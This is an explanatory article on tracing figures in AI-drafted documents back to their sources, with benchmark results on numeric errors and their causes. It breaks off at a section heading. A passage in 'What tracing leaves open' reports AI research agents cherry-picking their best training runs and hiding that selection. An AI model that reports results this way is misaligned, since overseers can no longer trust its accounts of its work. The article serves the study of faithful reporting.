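# Checking that every number in an AI-drafted document traces to its source

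## What does it mean for a figure to trace to its source?

AI assistants draft financial summaries, briefing notes and research papers from material that a person or another program gives them. These drafts often contain many numbers, and the reader usually doesn't see the table or results file behind them. Checking that a number traces to its source means finding the entry in the source that it came from and, if it was calculated, the calculation that produced it.

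A *figure*, from here on, is a number in a draft together with what the surrounding words present it as measuring. "12.4%" is only a number; "an operating margin of 12.4% in 2025" is a figure. (Charts and images are never called figures here.) The *source* is the document, table, database or result file that the draft ought to report. This small table will serve as the source throughout:

| | 2025 | 2024 |
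|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $412.6 million | $380.1 million |
| Operating margin | 11.8% | 12.4% |

Operating margin is the share of revenue left as profit after the costs of running the business. An assistant receives the table and a request for a paragraph on the year's results. A correct draft reads, "Revenue rose 8.6% to $412.6 million in 2025."

### How a model drafts from documents

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token is after any stretch of text. A token is a word or part of one, and a number like 412.6 often takes several. To produce a draft, the software gives the model the source documents and the user's request, picks a likely next token, appends it, and repeats until the text is complete. If the sources include a table of revenue figures, the table influences these probabilities, so the most likely continuation of "revenue rose to" is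 usually the right number. But the software generates that number token by token, just as it generates the word "rose", and doesn't copy it from a cell in the table.

Many assistants use *retrieval*, in which software searches a document collection or queries a database before the model writes, then adds the results to the model's input. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) shows a chat assistant that is asked for the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024, queries the World Bank's indicators, gets back 5.69201612823412, and answers 5.69%. Without retrieval, the answer would depend on what the model learned in training, which may not include a recent statistic. Retrieval supplies the missing information, but the model still writes the answer, and Solatorio warns that a model given correct data sometimes cites the right dataset beside the wrong value.

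You can't tell from a sentence's fluency whether this has happened. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that summarizers of the time were trained to assign high probability to the words of human-written summaries, which does not necessarily reward fidelity to the article. Training has changed a great deal since, but a wrong number still leaves a sentence as grammatical as the right one would.

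### Faithfulness and truth

A draft is *faithful* when it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and distinguishes it from factuality, which is agreement with the world. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a model summarized a news article about the race for London mayor and dated the election to 2016. The year is correct but appears nowhere in the article, so it is factual but unfaithful. If the company in the running example had miscounted its sales, "$412.6 million" would be faithful but false.

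Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions from background knowledge when they improve the summary. That seems reasonable for a sports report but is harder to defend for figures, because a reader cannot tell whether a number from the model's training is right and cannot check it against the source. Here, *numeric hallucination* therefore means any figure that a model states and the source does not support, even if the figure is true. *Benford's Curse* (2025) notes that no definition is universally accepted, and its own broad definition includes miscounting as well as misquoted, substituted and fabricated values.

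### Citation and provenance

A citation only points to a document. A draft might give the 2025 operating margin as 12.4% and link to a table. Even if the link works, the table is on topic, and 12.4% appears in it, the figure could still be wrong. Researchers have metrics for whether a cited passage supports a sentence, but the presence of a citation is weak evidence that it does.

*Provenance* is the record of which source entry, and which calculation, a figure came from. Database researchers have defined this idea precisely. Where-provenance is the address of the cell from which a value was copied. In an example from *Language-integrated provenance in Haskell* (2018), a phone number in a query result carries the label (agencies, phone, 2), for the table, the column and the row. The revenue figure in the running example would carry something like (results, revenue, 2025). A value keeps its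 address when copied but loses it in arithmetic. Under the rules in *Provenance Traces* (2008), a sum gets an empty label because it wasn't copied from any cell. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) describes both where-provenance and why-provenance, which is a set of input parts that suffice to explain an output. For a growth rate, that set is two cells, and a checker also needs the formula that combines them.

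*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013), an introduction to the web consortium W3C's standard for provenance records, gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The record leads from the chart back to data aggregated by region, then to the aggregation step, and then to the government dataset and list of regions which that step used. The error could be at any of these points, and a link to the government's website alone would not help the blogger find it.

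The record also has to connect each phrase to its own cell. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark for listing an answer's supporting cells as one undivided set. If a margin fell from 12.4% in 2024 to 11.8% in 2025, the false sentence "the margin rose from 11.8% in 2024 to 12.4% in 2025" has the same set of cells behind it as the correct one.

### Copied, rounded and derived figures

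A figure is *traceable* if the source gives that value, or the inputs needed to calculate it, for the same quantity, entity and period. The information a checker needs to confirm this depends on whether and how the value was changed between the source and the draft.

A copied figure, such as revenue of $412.6 million, traces to its source if a single source entry matches it in every respect, not just in value. Solatorio stores each source value in a record with its indicator, entity, time and unit, plus an identifier and details such as the dataset's version.

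A rounded or rescaled figure needs the same entry and a rule for what counts as equal. "$413 million" and "$0.4126 billion" both report the 2025 revenue properly. One natural rule, which Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, use on papers by AI research agents, accepts a figure if the source value rounds to it at the draft's own precision:

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Here *u* is the source value in the draft's unit, *v* is the value in the draft and *d* is its number of decimal places. $413 million passes because the difference is 0.4 and the limit is 0.5. $412 million fails, and so does $410 million, which many readers would accept as a round number. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made from the annual reports of large US companies, counts trailing zeros as imprecision and rounds both values to the coarser of the two precisions, so $410 million and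 even $400 million pass. Solatorio leaves the choice to a declared policy, which may include a tolerance that applies only beside a word like "about". But a tolerance as loose as 3% would accept "about $421.6 million", which swaps two digits of the source's $412.6 million.

A *derived* figure results from a calculation on source values. The 8.6% in the correct draft is nowhere in the table, and tracing it takes both revenue cells and the formula:

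(412.6 − 380.1) / 380.1 = 32.5 / 380.1 ≈ 8.55%, or 8.6% to one decimal place.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a general test that covers this case in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* is attributable to identified parts *P* of a source if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". In their example, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films are the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the theatrical editions. Derived figures often depend on premises like these. The growth rate, for example, depends on "rose" meaning relative to the year before.

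Rounding in the source also limits the precision of derived figures. The table gives revenue to the nearest $0.1 million, so the company's exact revenue growth could be anywhere from about 8.52% to 8.58%, and a press release based on the unrounded accounts might correctly print 8.5%. Growth in operating profit is much less certain. Multiplying revenue by margin gives a profit of about $48.7 million, up 3.3% from $47.1 million, but the rounding of the two margins alone allows any growth between roughly 2.4% and 4.2%. If a draft printed "3.3%", the figure would follow from the table but be more precise than the table supports.

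Experts working with Zhang and colleagues classified 300 figures from the management discussions of nine companies and found that nearly three in ten required a calculation. They could look up 212 directly. Another 58 compared one quantity across periods or categories, 22 combined two quantities, and 8 needed a longer calculation. The experts had started with 1,124 figures, but judged 824 of them impossible to work out from the tables and neighboring sentences supplied. The companies presumably had support for those figures somewhere in their records. Calling a figure untraceable therefore means only that it can't be traced to a particular source, which may be too small.

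### Five wrong figures, and what a search finds

The obvious automatic check is *value matching*, which tests whether the number occurs anywhere in the source. Here is how well it works on five corrupted versions of the running example.

| Figure in the draft | What the table supports | What went wrong | A search for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue of $421.6 million | $412.6 million | Digits swapped | Catches it |
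| 2025 revenue of $412.6 billion | $412.6 million | Wrong scale | Misses it, unless it converts units |
| 2025 operating margin of 12.4% | 11.8% | Real value, wrong year | Misses it |
| Revenue growth of 7.9% | 8.6% | Increase divided by the 2025 total | Flags it, and flags the correct 8.6% too |
| Customer retention rate of 94% | Nothing | No source | Catches it |

People also make several of these mistakes. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) examines 234 corrections in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The errors included capital of 30 million yen instead of 35 million, two tons instead of 20,000 tons, "per barrel" instead of "per gallon", and "sales" instead of "operating profit". Errors of magnitude and unit were almost absent from the two older collections of AI errors used for comparison, but those collections contain answers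 to questions, so they are weak evidence about assistants that draft from tables.

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes figures much like the invented retention rate. After extra training on financial text, a small model inserted stock phrases such as "operating cash flow of USD 1011 million" into summaries of unrelated inputs. Such figures are hard to spot by eye because their format and size are plausible. A search of the source catches them if the source is a table of four values, but in a 200-page annual report, a search for "94" would very likely find a match even though the retention rate was invented.

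The flag on the 7.9% doesn't help a reviewer find the error, because every derived figure gets one. Listing the inputs wouldn't help either, because both revenue cells are the right ones and 32.5 divided by 412.6 is 7.9%. The reviewer needs to see the formula to notice that the denominator is wrong.

The wrong-year margin is a *misattributed figure*, a value that is in the source but belongs to a different quantity, entity, period or run from the one in the draft. It passes the search because 12.4% is in the table, in the correct row and with the correct unit, but in the wrong column. The draft may not mention the column at all. In "revenue rose 8.6% to $412.6 million in 2025, with an operating margin of 12.4%", the reader infers the year for the margin from the first half of the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues have the judge interpret each sentence in its context before applying their test,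 so that the checker has a year to compare with the source.

Larger sources offer many more chances for a false match. One AI-written paper in the sample of Alfaqeeh and colleagues reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a component of its model. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting. Another paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the matching line recorded that a step took 1.57 seconds. Misattributed figures like these outnumbered figures with no source at all in that benchmark.

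### What tracing leaves open

Even if every figure in a draft traces to the right entry through the right calculation, the source may be wrong. Solatorio says the protocol guarantees "correspondence to a chosen source, not ultimate truth". Sources also change. For example, the company may restate its 2024 revenue next year. The W3C standard treats each revision of a document as a separate entity, so a good record identifies the version the draft used, but the reader still has to judge which version to believe.

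Tracing also doesn't show that the chosen figures are representative. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation, InnovationEval, in which AI agents did many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all. Each submitted result could trace to a real run. Once the evaluation removed selection that broke its rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

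Tracing figures cannot catch omissions, because the checker starts from the numbers in the draft. The sentence "Revenue rose 8.6% to $412.6 million" passes every test in this section, but someone who reads only that sentence will not learn that the operating margin fell.

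## How often do AI drafts get figures wrong?

On the most direct published test, three leading models of 2025 got roughly 4% to 11% of figures wrong with the source in front of them. Other tests give rates from under 1% to more than 50%, largely because they count different things. Take this draft from the running example:

> Revenue rose 8.6% to $412.6 million in 2025, with an operating margin of 12.4%. Revenue in 2024 was $380.1 million.

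One of the four figures in the draft, the margin, is wrong. The error rate is therefore 25% per figure, 50% per sentence and 100% per document. All three rates are correct, so an error rate means little unless you know whether it counts figures, sentences or documents.

### Restoring hidden figures in annual reports

The FAITH benchmark tests models on individual figures. Zhang and colleagues took sentences from the management discussions that 453 large US companies filed in 2024, hid one number at a time, and asked models to restore it. The models could see the report's tables (about 19 on average), the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences just before and after the gap. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and hinted at the type of answer, such as a percentage or an amount. The correct answer was the number the company had reported.

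The main set has 2,406 figures. The smaller set has the 300 that financial experts had judged answerable.

| Model | Wrong value or unit, main set | Wrong value, main set | Wrong value or unit, expert set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.8% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 49.8% | 42.1% | 44.3% |

Which model does best depends on what counts as an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored more values correctly than Claude Sonnet 4, but got the unit wrong more often. Under the test's rules, "20.2 million" is an error if the report has "$20.2 million", though a human editor would fix it without much worry.

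Claude Sonnet 4's error rate of 4.4% may also be too low. In the paper, the model got 97.0% of 1,606 direct lookups right, 82.6% of 635 comparisons across periods or categories, 94.1% of 135 calculations with two quantities, and 80% of ten longer calculations. That makes about 2,217 correct answers. Even if the model also got the remaining 20 figures right, its accuracy would be 93%, below the published 95.6%. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, and if it is the total, the error rate was at least 7%. The published numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 are consistent when checked the same way.

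The way Zhang and colleagues chose figures could have raised or lowered the error rates. They kept a figure in the main set only if Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 all classified it as answerable from the context. This probably removed some hard cases, and they acknowledge that the benchmark may understate the difficulty. But when they applied the same filter to figures that experts had already labeled, 11 of the 287 that passed (3.8%) were not answerable. That share is close to the best model's total error rate, so some of the errors counted in the main set may involve unanswerable figures.

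The paper also reports that top models fail on 10–20% of multi-step calculations, which in the main set means one or two misses out of only ten figures. On the eight such figures in the expert set, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and Claude Sonnet 4 missed five. Multi-step calculations are probably harder, but these samples are far too small to show by how much.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, often found the right digits but got the scale wrong, for example answering "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these errors alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. In another case, a property fund had paid $20.2 million for 90% of a venture that bought a shopping center for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million, leaving out the mortgage disclosed in a table in the report. Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated the mortgage, subtracted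 it from the price, and got the right answer.

FAITH still differs from ordinary drafting. An assistant writing a summary can leave out any figure it would have to calculate. FAITH requires a particular figure in a particular sentence, so its error rates could be higher than those in a cautious summary. But the surrounding sentence is already correct, so the model can't put the right number beside the wrong label.

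### Figures in summaries that models wrote freely

An older study did examine complete drafts. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) had several models summarize the management discussions from 1,000 US annual reports. For 20 randomly chosen reports, the lead author checked every number in three of the models' summaries against the report. The error rates were 6.48% for Claude 2.0, 3.97% for Claude 2.1 and 5.74% for GPT-4.

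These models are long obsolete, but the study's classification of errors is still useful. It has four types:

| Type of error | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number, with no basis in the report | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Arithmetic error | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch, a real number used for something else | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |

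Context mismatches, called misattributed figures here, were the most common type of error for all three models. In one arithmetic error, a summary listed a company's unsecured term loans as $600 million when the source report showed loans of $300 million and $250 million.

The percentages are shares of all the numbers checked, and they imply samples of only about 250 numbers for each Claude model and 120 for GPT-4, with 16, 10 and 7 errors respectively. These counts are too small to rank the models. The error types add up to 4.9% each for Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, less than the totals in the text, so the breakdown omits a few errors.

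Some of the judgments are debatable too. The paper's example of a context mismatch is a summary stating that subscriptions to an online marketplace "represented 89% of 2018 revenue". The report gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017. The summary omits 2017 but is correct about 2018, and the figure is traceable under the definition in the previous section. With one annotator and so few errors, judging a handful of cases like this differently would noticeably change the rates.

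Value matching can also raise many false alarms. In the study, nearly 24% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries appeared nowhere in the report, yet under 4% of its numbers were wrong. Most of the unmatched numbers came from rounding, subtraction or a growth calculation.

### Why rates with different units don't compare

Suppose a draft has *n* figures and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the draft contains at least one wrong figure is

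1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 4.4% per figure, a draft with 20 figures has about a 59% chance of containing at least one error. An assistant that gets 95 figures in 100 right can still make an error in most drafts of that length.

Counting errors per document instead of per number can reverse a ranking. By the rates that Cao and colleagues published, GPT-4 made more errors per number than Claude 2.1. But its summaries averaged only 5.8 numbers, against 11.6 for Claude 2.1. By the formula, those averages mean that about 29% of GPT-4's summaries would contain a wrong number, compared with 37% of Claude 2.1's. GPT-4 does better per document because it wrote fewer numbers, and a model that left numbers out altogether would get a perfect score by that measure.

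Errors in AI drafts tend to cluster. An assistant that reads the wrong column may get five figures wrong in one paragraph and none in the next ten documents. For a given error rate per figure, clustering leaves fewer documents with errors but more errors in each. Converting between the error rate per figure and the share of documents with errors therefore requires knowing the number of figures per draft and roughly how errors cluster.

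The error rate can be much higher when counted by response than by claim. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, about 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error, according to Aigazine's report on the model's system card (the document a company publishes about a model's tests and risks). The AI model that graded the responses had web access and was checking whether claims were true, so neither figure measures faithfulness to a source.

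A single report withdrawn over AI errors can't show how often AI drafts get figures wrong, because nobody knows how many similar reports were sound or had errors that no one noticed.

### What the grounding leaderboards count

Several leaderboards rank models by how well their responses stick to a supplied document, a property that AI researchers call *grounding*. These leaderboards usually give one verdict per response, regardless of the type of error.

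Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, asks models to summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Its own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declined to summarize. In the late 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model that had just been released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

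Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also got half the figures wrong on FAITH. It failed on more than half of the direct lookups in the main set, not just on calculations. The most likely reason it did better on summaries is that the tasks are very different. A summarizer can stay close to the article's wording and skip a difficult table, while FAITH requires one specific figure from about 19 tables. Whatever the reason, a low hallucination rate on summaries is no evidence that a model can reliably report figures from tables.

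Vectara compares hallucination rates across the articles' subjects, which include medicine, law and finance, but it doesn't separate errors in figures from other errors. A wrong dose in a medical summary would count the same as a wrong diagnosis, so a hospital can't learn how often numbers are wrong even from the medical results.

FACTS Grounding uses a stricter standard. A model receives an instruction, a document and a request, and judge models first check whether the response adequately addresses the request, then whether the document supports it (Google DeepMind, 2024). A response can therefore fail for being unhelpful even if everything in it is true. At launch, the test averaged the verdicts of three judge models over 1,719 examples.

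*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports grounding scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on the wider suite, which also tests knowledge and search, but scored about five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding. It also had a 13.6% hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard. These results suggest that a more capable model isn't necessarily more faithful to a document, though they don't show whether the difference has anything to do with figures.

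The judge matters as well. Vectara's researchers describe an alternative called FaithJudge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They built it because they saw limitations in existing detection methods, their own included in the comparison. FaithJudge is a language model that sees examples of hallucinations marked by people before it gives a verdict. Its tasks include writing text from structured data, which is close to drafting from a table, but the published rates combine that with summarizing and answering questions. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which also took both of the other tests:

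| Results from | What counts as a failure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A figure with the wrong value or unit | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* | A response that the judge model marks as a hallucination | 6.65% | 11.94% |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | A response that is unsupported or doesn't meet the request | 25.8% | 54.4% |

GPT-4.1's error rate is five times higher in the bottom row than in the top one because the tests used different documents, tasks and definitions of failure. The similar rates in the first two rows don't confirm each other, since one counts single figures and the other counts whole responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in every row, which is weak evidence that it was the more faithful of the two, but the size of its lead depends on the test.

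### Newer models

The newest models in FAITH are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The hallucination results that companies publish with new models often don't help, because many of them measure knowledge of the world. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly on a multilingual test of factual knowledge and said it was unsure on 55.2%. Those figures are useful if you want to ask the model a question without giving it a source, but they don't show whether it would copy an operating margin from the right column.

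Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives "barely any details" about the company's internal hallucination test, not even the number of items. A rate from such a test could help OpenAI track its own progress, but outsiders can't compare it with anything.

*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026), a newer benchmark, focuses on a single kind of numeric error. It asks models 204 questions to see whether they fabricate evidence for a metric that the target document doesn't contain, like the invented 94% retention rate in the running example. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%.

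So the best 2026 models seem to have largely stopped inventing metrics, at least when someone asks directly about a missing one. But HALC-Bench doesn't test for misattributed figures, the most common error in the summaries of annual reports, so it doesn't show how often the newest models make that error.

### Planted errors and the programs that look for them

Some benchmarks on financial documents test a *verifier*, a program or model that judges whether the source supports a claim, on *planted errors*, which are mistakes somebody inserted on purpose. The many wrong answers in these benchmarks therefore don't measure how often models make mistakes.

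In *PHANTOM*, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind from filings with the US securities regulator. They started with short passages, each with a question and a correct or deliberately wrong answer, and had people validate examples. They then surrounded the passages with more text from real filings, up to about 30,000 tokens, and varied where the evidence appeared. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) analyzed 15,443 pairs from this benchmark, each with one faithful and one wrong answer. Half of those answers are wrong by design, so the share of wrong answers doesn't measure how often an assistant would err.

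PHANTOM doesn't measure errors in figures separately either. Chen and colleagues found that only 71.1% of its wrong answers contain a digit. They also found that the wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0, so a program checking the answers could do fairly well by rejecting long ones without reading the filing.

Chen and colleagues had a model plant nine kinds of error, including wrong numbers, wrong dates and invented regulatory requirements, to see which ones a verifier misses. They kept 4,086 usable examples. Their baseline verifier was right 80.2% of the time overall, but its miss rate ranged from 5.3% for one kind of error to 46.8% for another. An overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors planted in the benchmark, which may be very different from the mix in real drafts. The verifier was also better at catching small edits than large rewrites, so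 it may be relatively good at catching swapped digits.

A redesigned prompt raised accuracy to 95.6%, but it has the verifier compare the answer with the question, the source and the correct answer. Someone checking a new draft doesn't have the correct answer.

### Correct figures in a misleading summary

A draft can mislead even when all its figures are right, as in the previous section's example, which didn't mention a fall in operating margin. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often something like this happens. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, all from the largest US companies in fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini summarized each document in bullet points, at about 4–5% of the original length. Two other models read either the original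 or the summary and decided whether the company's outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish.

The summary changed the decision for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of these changes are noise, since the same models also changed their decisions on 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls when they read the original again. But most are due to the summaries, and all four summarizing models tested changed decisions at least twice as often as rereading did. For about a quarter of the documents, switching to a different summarizer changed the decision.

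These rates count documents whose summary changed a decision, not wrong figures. Lee and colleagues suspected that the summaries kept headline results but dropped the comparisons and caveats around them. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When they added missing context back to the filing summaries that had changed a decision, 37% of the decisions returned to the original. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored 16–19%, so the missing context itself explains perhaps a fifth of the changes. Wrong figures could account for some of the rest, but the study didn't count them.

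Prompting the summarizer to keep the details needed to interpret each point reduced the share of changed decisions from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings. For earnings calls, the improvement was small enough to be chance. The readers in this experiment were all models, and human analysts might be harder or easier to mislead. An analyst who knows the company might notice that a summary reports revenue growth of 8.6% without mentioning margins, and go back to the table.

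## Why do models alter or misplace figures?

The same wrong figure can often come from more than one cause. The table lists six causes, the error each might produce in the running example, and what would probably make that error rarer. The links between causes and particular errors are inferences, because most of the experiments below isolated one cause and did not look at finished drafts.

| Cause | Possible error in the running example | What should reduce it |
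|---|---|---|
| The model writes a number in pieces | $421.6 million for $412.6 million | Better models, and sources supplied as text instead of page images |
| Some digits are more common in training text | $411.6 million for $412.6 million | Perhaps larger models, but this is untested |
| The model learned another value in training | 2025 margin of 12.4% | Better models, and instructions to use only the source |
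| The model attaches a value to the wrong label | 2025 margin of 12.4%, or revenue of $412.6 billion | Better models, clear labels and documented conventions |
| The model calculates wrongly | Growth of 7.9% | Better models and calculators for the arithmetic, a stated formula for the base |
| Training rewards a guess over a blank | Retention rate of 94% | Different scoring in training, and permission to leave a gap |

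### Writing a number in pieces

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. The number 412.6 takes five tokens in the first group (4, 1, 2, the point and 6) and probably three in the second (412, the point and 6).

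In a model with three-digit tokens, 412 and 421 are each a single token, so one wrong choice can turn $412.6 million into $421.6 million. A model that writes one digit at a time would have to get two digits in a row wrong.

Either mistake should be rare in a short number, but becomes more likely as the output gets longer. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a three-token number is correct 99.97% of the time, but a 10,000-token table is entirely correct only 37% of the time.

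*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven open models to write code containing every number in a list. The numbers were very long, with 28 digits in the published examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied a list of 100 numbers perfectly in every run, but no model ever copied a list of 300 or 500 in full. The test only recorded whether each exact number appeared in the output. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers, none did, presumably because the model had abandoned the task, so altered digits probably weren't the main problem.

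Newer models also struggle to copy long, repetitive text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro lists of 200 to 500 measurements to convert into Python lists. Some of the data came from periodic waves, so the same values recurred. All three models failed on a substantial share of the lists, and did worse as the lists got longer.

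Wen and colleagues think models mix two ways of copying. A model can track its position, so the 40th number it writes comes from the 40th number in the source. It can also search the source for the last few tokens it has written and copy whatever follows them. Searching fails when the same few tokens occur in several places. The researchers found signs of both methods in a small model they had trained to copy.

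Financial reports are full of nearly identical statements, like "operating margin was 11.8%" and "operating margin was 12.4%". A model that searches for matching words could copy the wrong year's margin, although Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

Swapped digits seem more likely when the source is an image, such as a scanned report. *Render Before Reading* (2026) had models transcribe the same pages from text and from images. Transcripts from text were nearly perfect, while those from images included transposed digits and miscounted zeros, mostly in long numbers. It is therefore better to give the assistant a table as text when possible.

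### Common digits in the training text

In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit *d* as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. *Benford's Curse* found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text and tested whether models reproduce it.

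The benchmark has seven types of mathematical problem, such as multiplying two numbers or continuing a sequence, with over 1,000 examples of each. All ten digits appear equally often in the correct answers, so those answers can't explain why the open models tested produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were much too rare. When Mistral-7B got an answer wrong, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small.

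To find the source of the bias, the researchers measured how strongly individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, favored each digit. The overall pattern closely matched the digit frequencies in the training text (correlation 0.949). Whenever the model was writing digits, the researchers switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored 1. This corrected some errors, including one where a model had copied 14100 from an equation as 14110.

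But the change also made some correct answers wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B on the task of finding roots to the nearest whole number, it corrected 4.96% of answers, yet accuracy fell by 0.80 percentage points, so it must have made about 5.8% of answers wrong. Across the 16 pairs of model and task in the paper, the effect on accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points. These neurons clearly affect which digits a model writes, but the experiment is weak evidence that digit bias causes many errors.

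The researchers don't claim to have shown that the training text causes the bias, and they worked with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Digit bias wouldn't explain the swap in the running example, since $421.6 million has a 2 where the source has a 1. A bias toward 1 would more naturally produce $411.6 million.

### Values learned in training

A model may have learned a different value in training from the one in its source. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this conflict in six models of the time, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered the questions without a document, then with one that gave either the correct answer or an altered one. For drug doses, the altered values ranged from 0.1 to 10 times the correct value.

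| Model | Kept its correct answer when the source was wrong | Followed the source when the source was wrong | Kept its wrong answer when the source was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% |

Wu and colleagues wanted models to give true answers, so they counted following a wrong document as an error. If the task is to report what the document contains, departing from it is the error instead. Claude Opus did best on their measure, but in 58.5% of the cases in the first column it would have put a figure in a draft that didn't match the document.

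Models were more likely to keep their own answer over a document's value when they had assigned that answer a high probability, or when the two values were far apart. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When the reference document's correct dose of 30 mg was changed to 45 mg, GPT-4o accepted the altered dose, but when it was changed to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg. GPT-4 also followed the document more often when told to adhere to it strictly than when told to use its judgment.

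Newer models usually follow a document if the conversation contains no other source. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models false statements about 450 facts, such as the director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. This suggests it's safer to supply the table at the start than to ask for the margin first and paste the table in afterwards. The questions were not about figures, however, so the rates for figures may differ.

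In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles with fictitious ones, keeping the text consistent (for example, the dead and injured still had to add up to the total casualties). All nine models did worse on reasoning questions about the fictitious versions. On arithmetic questions, six did significantly worse, by 4.7 to 7.2 percentage points.

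The wrong answers rarely matched the real-world ones, so the models weren't simply repeating what they had memorized. Familiar content seems to help them reason about a document in some other way. An assistant might therefore be a little less accurate on a small company's accounts than on a famous company's, though this experiment didn't include company accounts.

Learned values could still explain the wrong-year margin in the running example. If the model's training text predates the 2025 results, the latest margin it could have learned is 12.4%. Operating margins change every year, and *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which models most resisted new information about the kinds of facts that change over time or are disputed.

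### Attaching a value to the wrong label

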